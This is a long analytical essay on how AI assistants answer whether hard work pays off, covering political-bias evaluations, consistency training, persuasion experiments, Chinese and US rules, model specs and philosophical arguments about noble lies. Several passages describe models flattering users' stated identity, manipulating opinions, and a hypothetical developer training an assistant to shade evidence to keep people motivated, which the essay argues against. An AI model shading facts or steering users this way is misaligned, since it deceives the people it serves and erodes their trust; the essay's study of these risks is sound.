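A model might answer the request about hard work like this: "Hard work separates the rich from everyone else. Each extra year of school raises pay by 15%, and conscientious people earn far more than others. Luck plays some part, but effort matters more." The same model might answer the request about luck like this: "Luck separates the rich from everyone else. A computer simulation proved that talent hardly matters, and poor children almost never leave the poorest fifth. Effort plays some part, but luck matters more."

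Every piece of evidence in the replies is wrong or badly overstated. The average return to a year of school is probably around 5 or 6%, and one standard deviation more conscientiousness goes with only about 1.6% higher earnings. In the *Talent vs Luck* simulation, the most talented people ended up with about twice as much on average as people of average talent. About two thirds of American children from the poorest fifth move to a higher fifth. A grader looking for equal depth and willingness would still have little to object to, because the replies are almost the same length and each has a thesis, two pieces of evidence and a concession.

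If the model replaced these errors with correct figures, its even-handedness score would hardly change. The score could even fall, because the evidence sometimes favours one request over the other. Suppose one user asks for an argument that poor children have the same chances as rich ones, and another for an argument that their chances are worse. The income records clearly support the second claim. A model that said so to both users would help one and contradict the other, and a grader might count that as bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focused on accuracy appeared biased when the facts favoured one side.

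The test should still give a lower even-handedness score to a model that writes three careful paragraphs about luck and a few grudging lines about hard work. Anthropic published the prompts and the grading instructions, so other researchers could add pairs of prompts about effort and check the facts in each reply.

### Training models to be consistent

An answer can give both sides equal length and still favor one through wording or order. "Hard work pays, but family background matters" and "Family background matters, but hard work pays" contain the same claims but differ in emphasis. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques that can tilt an answer in this way, such as adding caveats to only one side.

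Researchers gave models matched requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. One grader scored whether the tone and framing were consistent across each pair, and another scored whether each reply was helpful. They used both scores because a model can do well on either one while answering badly. It can keep its tone consistent by hedging everything, which is unhelpful, or it can be helpful by arguing whatever the user wants, which makes every reply one-sided.

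GPT-5.5 scored 38% for consistency of tone and 76% for helpfulness, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47% and 88%. Anthropic's test, in which GPT-5 scored 89%, uses different criteria, so that score does not mean GPT-5 was fairer than GPT-5.5.

Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with about 500 prompts for each score. Its consistency of tone rose from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness from 52% to 95%, which put it ahead of every larger model they tested. They used GPT-5.5 to grade the results and a different model to guide the training, which makes it less likely that Qwen had only learned what one grader scores highly.

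This kind of grading could detect a model that described successful people as "hard-working" but put quotation marks around "privilege". But neither score measures whether the figures in an answer are right. The training method also carries a risk for factual questions. In one part of the training, the researchers prepared a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer for each topic, and a reply midway between them earned the highest reward for balance. If the right-leaning answer said that effort explains 80% of the differences in income and the left-leaning one said 0%, a reply of 40% would be midway, but no study has measured such a figure. This may rarely happen, because the grader is supposed to judge framing, not numbers, but anyone who trains a model this way should check its factual answers before and after.

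### One-sided answers

Most users don't send mirrored requests. They ask one question and read one answer, so what matters to them is whether that answer leaves something out. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes a test of about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five versions, which range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults:

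- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

If a user asks, "Why should I pay for people who are too lazy to work?", OpenAI's grader should penalise a reply that insults the poor or scolds the user. It should also penalise one that covers only personal responsibility or only the obstacles poor people face. It has no category for factual errors, so a reply that covered both sides with invented statistics could score well. The test also left out answers written with web search, which an assistant might use to look up current figures.

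Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The two older models scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. In the multiple-choice tests by Törnberg and Schimmel, models shifted their answers much further towards conservatives, but those tests stated who was asking, while OpenAI varied the wording of the question. Assistants may respond differently to a user's stated identity than to the user's tone.

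OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political and 5% of those were biased, only 0.005% of all responses would be biased. For a person asking whether hard work pays, the relevant figure would be the 5%, the rate of bias among political responses.

The Washington Post got much less favorable results in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), for which it put questions from Westwood's team to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for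 DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93%.

OpenAI told Schaul that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products. The word limit probably matters, because a model limited to 30 words may cut the other side first. But people ask assistants for short answers, and 30 words are enough to say both that effort usually helps and that family background matters.

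The reporter's method would detect an answer about wealth that mentioned only inheritance or only hard work, but it would not distinguish a good reason from a bad one. When models were asked whether the United States should use its military to seize new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The Decoder objects that on some topics, asking for a conservative answer would mean treating established facts as opinions. The same objection could apply to some claims about effort. A model shouldn't invent a case that parents' income makes no difference just to make its answer look balanced.

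A model can look balanced overall even when most of its answers are one-sided, as Grok's results show. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* divides Grok's answers into three groups, which are apparently left only (40%), right only (33%) and both (27%). The two sides nearly cancel out across all the questions, but someone who asked Grok a single question had almost a three in four chance of getting only one side.

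### 148,000 texts from the Swedish election

The same problem affects the largest of these tests. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied six models before Sweden's 2026 election. They combined 107 political issues with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. This gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total.

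Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text on a five-point scale from entirely for the proposal (+2) to entirely against it (−2), or marked it as a refusal. The researchers averaged these ratings to get each model's position on each issue, then compared it with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

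Chalmers University of Technology, the university behind the project, announced the results in October under the headline *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok was the exception. But a model can average out to the middle without writing balanced texts. If it wrote ten texts on whether people get rich through hard work, its average would be 0 if all ten were balanced, but also if five said that hard work is everything and five said that it counts for nothing. Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge this, and their fuller results help to separate the two cases. With neutral prompts, most of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 issues, while most of Grok's were balanced on only 9.

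The neutral prompts may not have been entirely neutral. The paper's example asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites a case in favour. This could explain why no model mostly opposed any proposal when given these prompts. The researchers had also not finished checking the AI grader's labels against human judgement, so the exact percentages are less certain than they might seem from the number of texts.

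None of the 107 issues is about mobility or the rewards of effort. Several are about policies that people often defend with beliefs about those topics, including higher taxes on the rich and stricter requirements for people on benefits. This method would detect a model that gave only arguments for stricter rules when asked to write about benefits, but it wouldn't detect a false claim used to support those arguments, such as that most poor people don't work.

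All six models complied at least 97% of the time when a prompt asked for an argument against a proposal, and 83 to 93% of the time when it asked for an argument in favour. A student who asks for an essay on why hard work always pays will therefore probably get one. A label such as "only for" doesn't show whether that essay should mention the evidence against its thesis.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and about 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The gap between those figures shows why a grader should report accuracy separately. A developer could not tell from a single pass-or-fail score whether an answer about effort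 had the wrong mobility rate or the right rate and a slanted explanation.

### How assistants change readers' minds

A bad answer does little harm if nobody believes it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this. Its three experiments, with 76,977 people, measured how well 19 models could change opinions on 707 political issues. Some of the models had extra training to make them more persuasive.

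Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual. These percentages are relative to a model's persuasiveness without the change, so a 51% increase would raise a hypothetical 4-point shift in opinion on a 100-point scale to about 6 points.

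Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims the models made. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These methods worked by getting models to find and use information quickly, and some of that information was apparently wrong.

A developer who trains an assistant to motivate people by encouraging belief in hard work might therefore end up with one that produces more false statistics, even without wanting it to deceive anyone. The experiments tested political persuasion, not encouragement, so the same trade-off might not appear. Developers could easily check by counting the errors in the assistant's answers before and after the training.

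False claims aren't necessarily more persuasive than true ones. In experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025), people talked with AI about how to vote. Stray and colleagues cite these experiments as consistent with the view that factual, rational arguments persuade best. Both findings could be right if readers respond to what looks like evidence and can't check it during a conversation. To someone who doesn't know the research, a claim that a year of school raises earnings by 15% sounds just as factual as a claim that it raises them by 5%.

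Most assistants aren't trying to persuade anyone about effort. But Stray and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues as evidence that conversations with a model can change political attitudes even when nobody intends it. Phan and colleagues describe the same study more strongly, as showing that models frequently manipulate users' opinions. The milder description is more useful here because an assistant could change what people believe about effort just by mentioning the same side of the evidence every time.

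Writing help may have a similar effect. Bruinsma and colleagues cite experiments by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) and Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in which biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes, and note that users don't always realise it. A student who accepts an assistant's suggested sentences for an essay on the American Dream might come to agree with them.

In a 2026 study by Mernyk and colleagues, people found a nonpartisan AI voter guide trustworthy, and using it affected how they intended to vote. Stray and colleagues argue that no sensible definition of neutrality can require an assistant to have no influence, because the assistant would then have to hide the facts most likely to change someone's view.

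A change in belief does not by itself show that an assistant has steered its reader, because the reader may have moved closer to the evidence. The figures in Jensen's trial partly corrected Dominican boys' pessimism about schooling, while the animations in the five-country study made Americans too pessimistic about poor children's prospects.

### An experiment on beliefs about effort

The persuasion experiments above measured political opinions and voting intentions. To find out how an assistant affects belief in the rewards of effort, researchers could have people ask it "Does hard work pay off?" and randomly assign each person to receive one of four answers. The answers would describe only the return to effort, only family background, both, or something unrelated.

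Everyone would then estimate how much a person gains by working harder, how much of the difference between people's incomes effort explains, and how often poor children reach the top. If the answer about family background lowered people's estimates of the return to effort, they would have drawn a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. If the answer that covered both left that estimate unchanged, it would be better, regardless of its approval score.

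The experiment would have to be large to detect effects on political views. The animations shifted left-wing respondents' support for redistribution by only 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group, or about 25,000 across all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two groups. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had more than three times as many participants.

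Such a study would also have to follow people for months, because the animations' effect on beliefs had begun to fade after a week. It would have to record what people do as well as what they think. Someone who uses an assistant regularly might ask about work and success again and get a similar answer each time, which could sustain a belief that would fade after a single reading. Researchers could test this by giving some participants one conversation and others one every month, then comparing how many in each group sign up for a course or apply for a better job.

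## Rules that governments and developers have made

Governments and developers already have rules that affect what people can post, or assistants can write, about effort. China's internet regulator specifically told platforms to act against the claim that hard work is useless. The American government and OpenAI have more general rules on truth and neutrality, so readers have to infer how they apply to the question "Does hard work pay off?"

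### China's campaign against pessimism

On 22 September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a two-month campaign against the malicious incitement of negative emotions. Wang (2025), in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, lists its four targets:

- inciting extreme antagonism between groups
- promoting fear and anxiety
- stoking online violence and hostility
- excessively amplifying pessimism and negativity

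In its campaign against inciting negative sentiment, China's cyberspace regulator classed claims that effort doesn't pay off as pessimism. According to Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments*, the regulator objected to "absolutist views", such as that hard work is useless or that education is useless, and to memes in which people belittle themselves too much. Liu, in *China's internet censors have a new target*, quotes its complaint about content that "selectively exaggerates negative cases". Local officials had to inspect social media, short-video and livestreaming platforms and penalise serious violations.

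The campaign's stated aim was a more civilised and rational internet. CCTV, the state broadcaster, defended it in an editorial, arguing that everyone's tiredness and anxiety deserve respect but that nobody should amplify them to attract traffic (quoted in Kuo, *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics*). Some of the campaign's other targets, such as fake disaster reports and bogus experts who make people anxious about jobs to sell them courses, would worry regulators in many countries. That November, People's Daily (2025), the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that President Xi Jinping had called for a confident, rational and positive mentality online.

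The two best-known people to face penalties had talked about inequality and the prospects of the poor. Hu Chenfeng made videos about what people on low incomes can afford. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) describes a 2023 video in which he took a 78-year-old woman shopping with her monthly pension of 107 yuan (about $15). The money bought rice, flour, eggs and a few pork chops. He later became famous for dividing people into "Apple" and "Android" types, roughly the well-off and everyone else. His posts disappeared in September 2025, and he had not returned by December.

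Zhang Xuefeng, a former tutor with 65 million followers, advised students to choose degrees that lead to jobs. Kuo reports that he thought students from poor families had little chance of entering elite professions such as finance or medicine without connections. Wang writes that all of Zhang's accounts were banned, while the BBC's *China launches campaign to keep killjoys off the internet* reports only that he could not gain new followers. The restrictions ended on 22 October. Wang reports that in his first livestream afterwards, Zhang told viewers that every university subject had great potential and that graduates of any of them could find satisfying work.

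The authorities gave no reason for punishing Zhang, so it may not have been for doubting that effort is enough. He had also promised to donate at least 100 million yuan if China invaded Taiwan, which may have embarrassed them. Hu's case is just as unclear, and according to the BBC, his posts were removed the week before the campaign began.

Bloggers who promoted "lying flat", which means giving up on competition and living on very little, had questioned the rewards of effort more directly. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) reports that platforms removed several of these bloggers a few weeks before the campaign. One had documented a life of cheap hostels, internet cafes and a single takeaway meal a day. The platforms cited unexplained "content violations" and began promoting stories that encouraged young people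 to stay optimistic in low-paid jobs.

Young people in China had reasons to be pessimistic. Global Voices puts youth unemployment at 18.9% in August 2025, the highest since the government changed how it counts in December 2023. A record 12.2 million graduates were entering the job market that year. The regulator's concern was not new, since *China's fears over the economy and its Gen Z 'lying flat'* (Confino, 2023) had described an earlier campaign against gloomy short videos.

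Hard work can still help when unemployment is high, because a graduate who prepares better may have a better chance of finding a job. The studies described earlier suggest that effort usually brings some return, though most of them come from Europe and North America. But when jobs are scarce, many people who work hard will fail to find one, and a censor could easily mistake their accounts of what happened for the claim that effort is pointless.

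Wang argues that the campaign's vague criteria encouraged this kind of mistake, because platforms found it safer to hide or delete posts than to judge them carefully. David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, a research group, thinks the vagueness helps the authorities, since people who don't know the limits will censor themselves. The social scientist Simon Luo told the BBC that people who complain about their prospects have not necessarily given up on work, and that they might feel worse without the relief of complaining. These are predictions, and it is equally uncertain whether removing gloomy posts makes anyone work harder.

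The regulator could have defended its rule more easily as a measure against false claims if it had also objected to false optimism. The evidence supports neither "hard work always succeeds" nor "hard work is useless", but the examples in Newsgd's account are all pessimistic. Zhang's remark about poor students differed from both claims because it concerned family background, not whether studying helps.

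The campaign does not appear to have covered chatbots. Newsgd's account mentions AI only as a way to make violent or shocking material. The China Media Project lists a separate three-month campaign, begun in June 2025, against deepfakes, unauthorised voice cloning and manipulation by algorithms. That campaign required labels on synthetic content, which is a separate issue from how chatbots should describe the rewards of effort. A user who posted a chatbot's gloomy answer on social media could still have broken the September rules.

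### What American agencies must ask of the AI they buy

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. That December, White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply them in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

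The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer truthfully when users want facts or analysis, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The ideological neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

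Neither principle mentions effort or mobility, so what follows is inference. Suppose a federal benefits office buys a chatbot and a claimant asks it whether hard work pays off. Under the truth principle, the chatbot should answer that working harder usually raises a person's income, but by an uncertain amount. A vendor worried about the neutrality principle might make the chatbot hedge even on well-established facts, such as the link between parents' and children's incomes. The memo does not rank the two principles.

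The ban on building in partisan judgements applies only to developers who do it intentionally. A model that leaned left because of its training data, without anyone intending it, might not break the ban, though it could still fail the broader requirement to be neutral. The exception for judgements that users prompt is also hard to interpret. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested changed their answers when a user claimed to be a conservative Republican. A vendor could argue that the user had prompted the change, even if the user only wanted an honest answer.

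The rules bind agencies, which pass them on to vendors through contracts. They don't cover national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there. They also don't regulate what ChatGPT tells a student at home, although they could affect it if a developer finds it easier to train one model for everyone. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

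At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the instructions that tell the model how to respond when evidence is contradictory, and for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. An agency can cancel the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

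Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. Agencies have to add the new terms to an existing contract only where practicable, or at the latest before extending it. The criticism about self-evaluation seems especially relevant to questions about effort, because a vendor could provide all four required items without showing what its model tells people about mobility. The memo's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics and, like Anthropic's test, would miss false figures. Agencies may also request scores for honesty and accuracy, which would help more if the tests included questions with known answers, such as how many poor children reach the richest fifth.

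### OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model, now called GPT, should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

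Applied to effort, this would rule out the sycophancy that Törnberg and Schimmel measured. GPT could write a speech on why hard work matters most if a conservative asked for one. If the same person asked whether hard work pays, GPT should give the same estimate it would give a progressive. Under a section on context, GPT should use past conversations and memories to understand what people intend, so it could remember that someone is considering evening classes and talk about the return to effort.

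The new Spec also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". GPT may raise facts or consequences that a person has overlooked, but the decision is theirs. If a discouraged student asks whether it is worth going on, GPT could point out that they might later regret dropping out. It should not decide that the student needs encouragement and therefore leave out what is known about family background.

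OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want models to pursue that goal on their own. OpenAI values people's autonomy and does not want to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. This seems to imply that GPT should not exaggerate the rewards of effort to keep people productive or society stable, even if the exaggeration worked.

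Developers are a harder case because they can also ask for a perspective. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) notes that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A company that built a career-coaching app on GPT could presumably tell it to stress what effort can achieve, and the app's users might mistake its answers for neutral ones. GPT should still be honest enough not to invent figures, but it is less clear how much it could leave out.

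The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), covered some of this in more detail. It told the model not to follow a developer's instructions without telling the user if that would mislead the user, unless the developer had marked the instructions confidential. It also listed ways of steering people, including hiding relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial topics. An answer that mentioned only hard work or only family background could therefore count as steering, as could declining to answer.

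In a 2025 example close to the subject of mobility, a user asks for scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by ethnicity and parents' education. The model is supposed to give the figures, such as an average of 903 for students whose parents did not finish high school and 961 for those whose parents finished but went no further. It should also say that many underlying factors influence the differences. Refusing counts as a violation. A model that followed this example would give mobility figures when asked, with a similar note that they don't measure how hard anyone worked.

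Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but some of these passages may not have survived. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. "Does hard work pay off?" is difficult partly because GPT must work out which claim the user means. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* stresses good judgement in situations that instructions don't address. This question probably needs such judgement, but judgement is harder to check than adherence to a rule. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

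Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies even more on judgement. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the contrast has, if anything, grown. Under this approach, Claude would work out what an honest and considerate person would tell this user about effort. Such a person would not flatter a successful user or give a discouraged one false hope, but two honest people could still disagree about whether to begin with effort or family background. Anthropic's even-handedness test shows more concretely what the company wants on political subjects.

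### Where the rules agree and conflict

The table applies the Chinese, American and OpenAI rules to four short statements. All the entries are inferences except the one that the Chinese regulator named.

| Statement | Chinese campaign, if someone posts it | US principles, if an agency's chatbot writes it | OpenAI's Spec, if GPT writes it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard work is useless | Named target | Conflicts with truth-seeking | Conflicts with objectivity |
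| Anyone who works hard will succeed | Not a target | Conflicts with truth-seeking | Conflicts with objectivity |
| Poor students seldom enter elite professions without connections | Possibly risky, given Zhang's case | Acceptable if the evidence supports it | Acceptable if the evidence supports it |
| Working harder usually helps, but nobody knows exactly how much | Probably safe | Acceptable | Acceptable |

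All three sets of rules count against saying that hard work is useless. The American and OpenAI rules do so because the statement is probably false, whereas the Chinese regulator was concerned with its effect on people's mood. That concern explains why the equally false statement about success is safe on Chinese social media. The rules conflict most over true statements that might discourage people. An official who wants a positive mentality online has a reason to remove them, but a developer who follows the American principles or OpenAI's Spec has a reason to include them.

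In another OpenAI example from 2025, a user asks for posts that will stir anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Britain by emphasising their economic anxieties. The model should decline, but offer to write about personal finance and the British economy for a broad audience. OpenAI objects to targeting a particular group, so a user could still ask for a bleak article about young people's prospects, the kind of message the Chinese campaign restricted.

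These rules could conflict if a government applied a ban on pessimism to chatbots. The 2025 Spec required models to follow local law within limits, but also to tell the user in each response what type of information they had removed and why. A user in that country who asked whether hard work leads to success would at least know that the answer was incomplete.

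## Arguments over protecting a useful belief

China's regulator judged claims about effort by their effect on people's mood, and an AI developer might be tempted to do the same. If the developer found that users who read about family background became slightly less willing to study, it could train its assistant to say more about effort and less about background, without having it say anything false. Philosophers since Plato have argued about whether a belief's good effects can justify distorting the truth.

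### Hayek's dilemma

In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek discusses the belief that effort pays off. He defends free markets but denies that they reward merit. He compares the market to a game of skill and luck. Players can insist that nobody cheats, but it makes no sense to call the result just or unjust. In his account, pay depends on what a service is worth to its buyers, however hard the seller worked, and the main purpose of high pay is to draw people into work that others want done.

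Hayek didn't think income was mostly luck. He suspected that income within a single trade matches ability and hard work better than people usually admit. How one trade fares compared with another depends more on circumstances its members can't foresee or control.

Hayek then considers the view that people will tolerate large inequalities only if they believe most people get roughly what they deserve. He denies that markets began with this belief. Late medieval scholars had given up looking for the "just price" and taught that any competitive price was just if it involved no fraud, monopoly or violence. The idea that success proves merit grew stronger later, particularly among successful people.

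Yet he thinks it important for people to believe that their well-being depends mainly on their own efforts, because few things make a person more energetic. He expects most members of a society to benefit when this belief is common. But it also leads to exaggerated confidence that effort is rewarded, which must seem "a bitter irony and severe provocation" to people who are just as able but have failed. He regrets that popular writers such as Samuel Smiles and Horatio Alger defended free enterprise by claiming that it regularly rewards the deserving, and that the public seems to understand no other defence.

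Hayek calls it "a real dilemma" how far to encourage the young to believe that they will succeed if they really try, rather than emphasise that some unworthy people will succeed and some worthy ones will fail. He worries about losing the energy of confident people, and about whether the majority would accept unequal rewards without "such partly erroneous beliefs". He leaves the dilemma unresolved, so it is misleading to quote him as simply recommending or debunking the belief.

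Hayek had been less torn in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). Econlib's *Hayek on You Didn't Build That* (2023) quotes him there as saying that a man's conviction that he owes everything to his own exertions, skill and intelligence "may be largely false" but is very good for his energy. He also suspects that people often succeed because they believe this, whereas Piketty thought success produces the belief. Hayek did accept an assured minimum income, as Lemieux notes in *Social Justice as a Tribal Remainder*.

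### The case for shading the evidence

The argument for making an answer rosier than the evidence has three premises:

1. Believing that effort pays off makes people's lives better.
2. An accurate answer would weaken the belief.
3. The harm from weakening it would outweigh the loss of accuracy.

Plato gave the best-known defence of a useful falsehood. In the *Republic*, Socrates proposes telling the citizens of an ideal city a "noble lie" that they are all children of the same earth, and that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. The story is meant to make them care for one another and accept their places. It also allows for social mobility, because the city must promote any child of bronze parents who turns out to contain gold.

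The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reached a similar position from utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. In the extracts collected in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he argues that it may be right to teach one group openly what it would be wrong to teach another. A complicated rule with sensible exceptions can do harm if people apply it badly, so it may be better for most people to believe a simpler one. He accepts that this doctrine should stay fairly secret too. Peter Singer applies the point to charity, arguing that if telling people to make great sacrifices for strangers would lead them to ignore morality altogether, it would be better to ask for less in public. Someone who reasoned this way about effort could tell the public that hard work pays and leave the details about luck to specialists.

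Saul Smilansky (2024), in *The Reality of Free Will*, defends an illusion closely related to the belief in effort. Many people think they could have chosen differently even if everything about them and the world had been the same. Smilansky doubts that anyone has this kind of freedom, though he thinks people have enough ordinary control to make some praise and blame fair. He argues that if people fully grasped the truth, they would see their efforts and achievements as the result of circumstances they never chose. He fears that this would make them cynical and damage their self-respect, so he advises leaving the illusion in place for as long as the public can sustain it, even though he calls its role demeaning and tragic.

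The essay *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* argues that people would be better off without the false belief, and that Smilansky's view could motivate systematic deception. In *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism* (2025), Smilansky describes the question of what to do about the missing freedom as partly empirical, so evidence that people cope well with the truth should count against his view. His advice is also not enough for a developer, because leaving an illusion undisturbed is different from reinforcing it when someone asks directly whether it is true.

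In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended what he called epistemic paternalism, which means controlling what information people receive in order to improve their judgement. For example, courts often keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. Goldman's aim was to help people reach true conclusions, so his argument could justify leaving out the *Talent vs Luck* simulation if readers tended to mistake it for data about real careers. It doesn't support hiding mobility rates to keep people working, because that would make their beliefs less accurate. The courts' rule is also public, and lawyers for both sides can argue over how the judge applies it.

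### Whether the policy could survive being known

In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), his own examples are principles that would defeat their purpose if announced. Shading the evidence has the same problem, because users who saw the notice "This assistant may overstate the rewards of effort when that would be good for you" would have reason to discount what the assistant told them about effort.

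Suppose, as an invented example, that extra training pays off in 60% of occupations. A well-informed, honest assistant recommends it for exactly those, so its "yes" is always right. A shading assistant also says "yes" for three quarters of the other occupations, or 90% of all occupations in total. A user who knows this policy from the notice should put the chance that a "yes" is true at 67% (0.60 / 0.90), only slightly above the 60% they could have assumed without asking. Even people whose training would pay off lose the reassurance an honest answer would have given them.

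Kant's test isn't decisive by itself. Police can't announce the date of a raid without ruining it, and few people think this makes the raid unjust. But police can announce that they carry out surprise raids, whereas a developer that announced a policy of occasional exaggeration would undermine the belief it wanted to protect.

Rawls made publicity a requirement for principles of justice. People choosing the principles should assume that everyone will know them and know that others know them too. One reason is that citizens can't freely endorse rules whose justification they don't understand. Another is that people are more likely to support institutions they see as just. Hayek worried that many people might not tolerate the market if they knew how much depended on chance. If he was right, a market society that relied on the belief that pay follows merit would fail Rawls's requirement. Defenders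 of the market could openly make the older argument that Hayek preferred, that competition can be fair even when its results aren't deserved.

Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, objects to using publicity to test moral theories. He argues that the test begs the question, because teaching a theory is itself an action and theories differ on which actions are right. He also argues that the test is too strict, because nearly every theory could fail it. Most theories require people to prevent a disaster if they can do so with little sacrifice, and in some imaginable case the only way to do that would be to make everyone stop believing the theory.

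These are good objections to publicity as a test of whether a moral theory is true. They give less support to a developer who wants to slant answers about effort, because they rely on imagined disasters, and a student asking about evening classes is an ordinary case. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick's view that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. But *Publicity in morality*, a reply to them, points out that they also accept that there are strong reasons for openness in most circumstances.

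Eggleston also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between asking which theory people ought morally to try to believe and asking which theory has the best support. People who ask an assistant "Does hard work pay off?" normally want to know what the evidence supports. Someone who wants to know what to tell themselves before an exam is asking a different question, and an assistant can help with that without changing its account of the evidence.

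### Who decides, and who pays

Bernard Williams mocked Sidgwick's position as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In this picture, a small elite works out what is best, while the people it governs live by simpler beliefs the elite has chosen for them. Sidgwick could reply that the elite might really know better. A developer that slanted its AI's answers to protect a useful belief about effort couldn't yet make that reply, because researchers don't know enough. The experiments on changing people's beliefs found mostly small effects, on particular groups, and seldom tested what happens when an overly optimistic person learns the truth.

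Deception can also damage trust in people who are being honest. *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* presents an interview with Singer as confirmation that his revised moral views are a noble lie. That reading may be wrong, but someone who has defended secrecy in print can't easily prove that they mean what they say. An assistant known to exaggerate for people's own good would similarly struggle to be believed when it had good news.

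In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argues that people who deceive others to help them tend to overrate the benefits and overlook the harms. She recommends considering the deception from the deceived person's viewpoint and looking first for an honest alternative. By that standard, the argument for shading is incomplete without the premise that no honest answer would do nearly as much good.

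That premise is doubtful. An accurate answer includes the finding that effort usually brings some return, so it should weaken only an exaggerated belief. Accurate figures can also increase effort, as they did among the Dominican boys who had underestimated how much schooling raises earnings. The second premise is weak for the same reason. Someone who defends shading the answer would have to show that the exaggeration itself helps people, as it helps some in the Bénabou–Tirole model, and that it helps most of those who read it.

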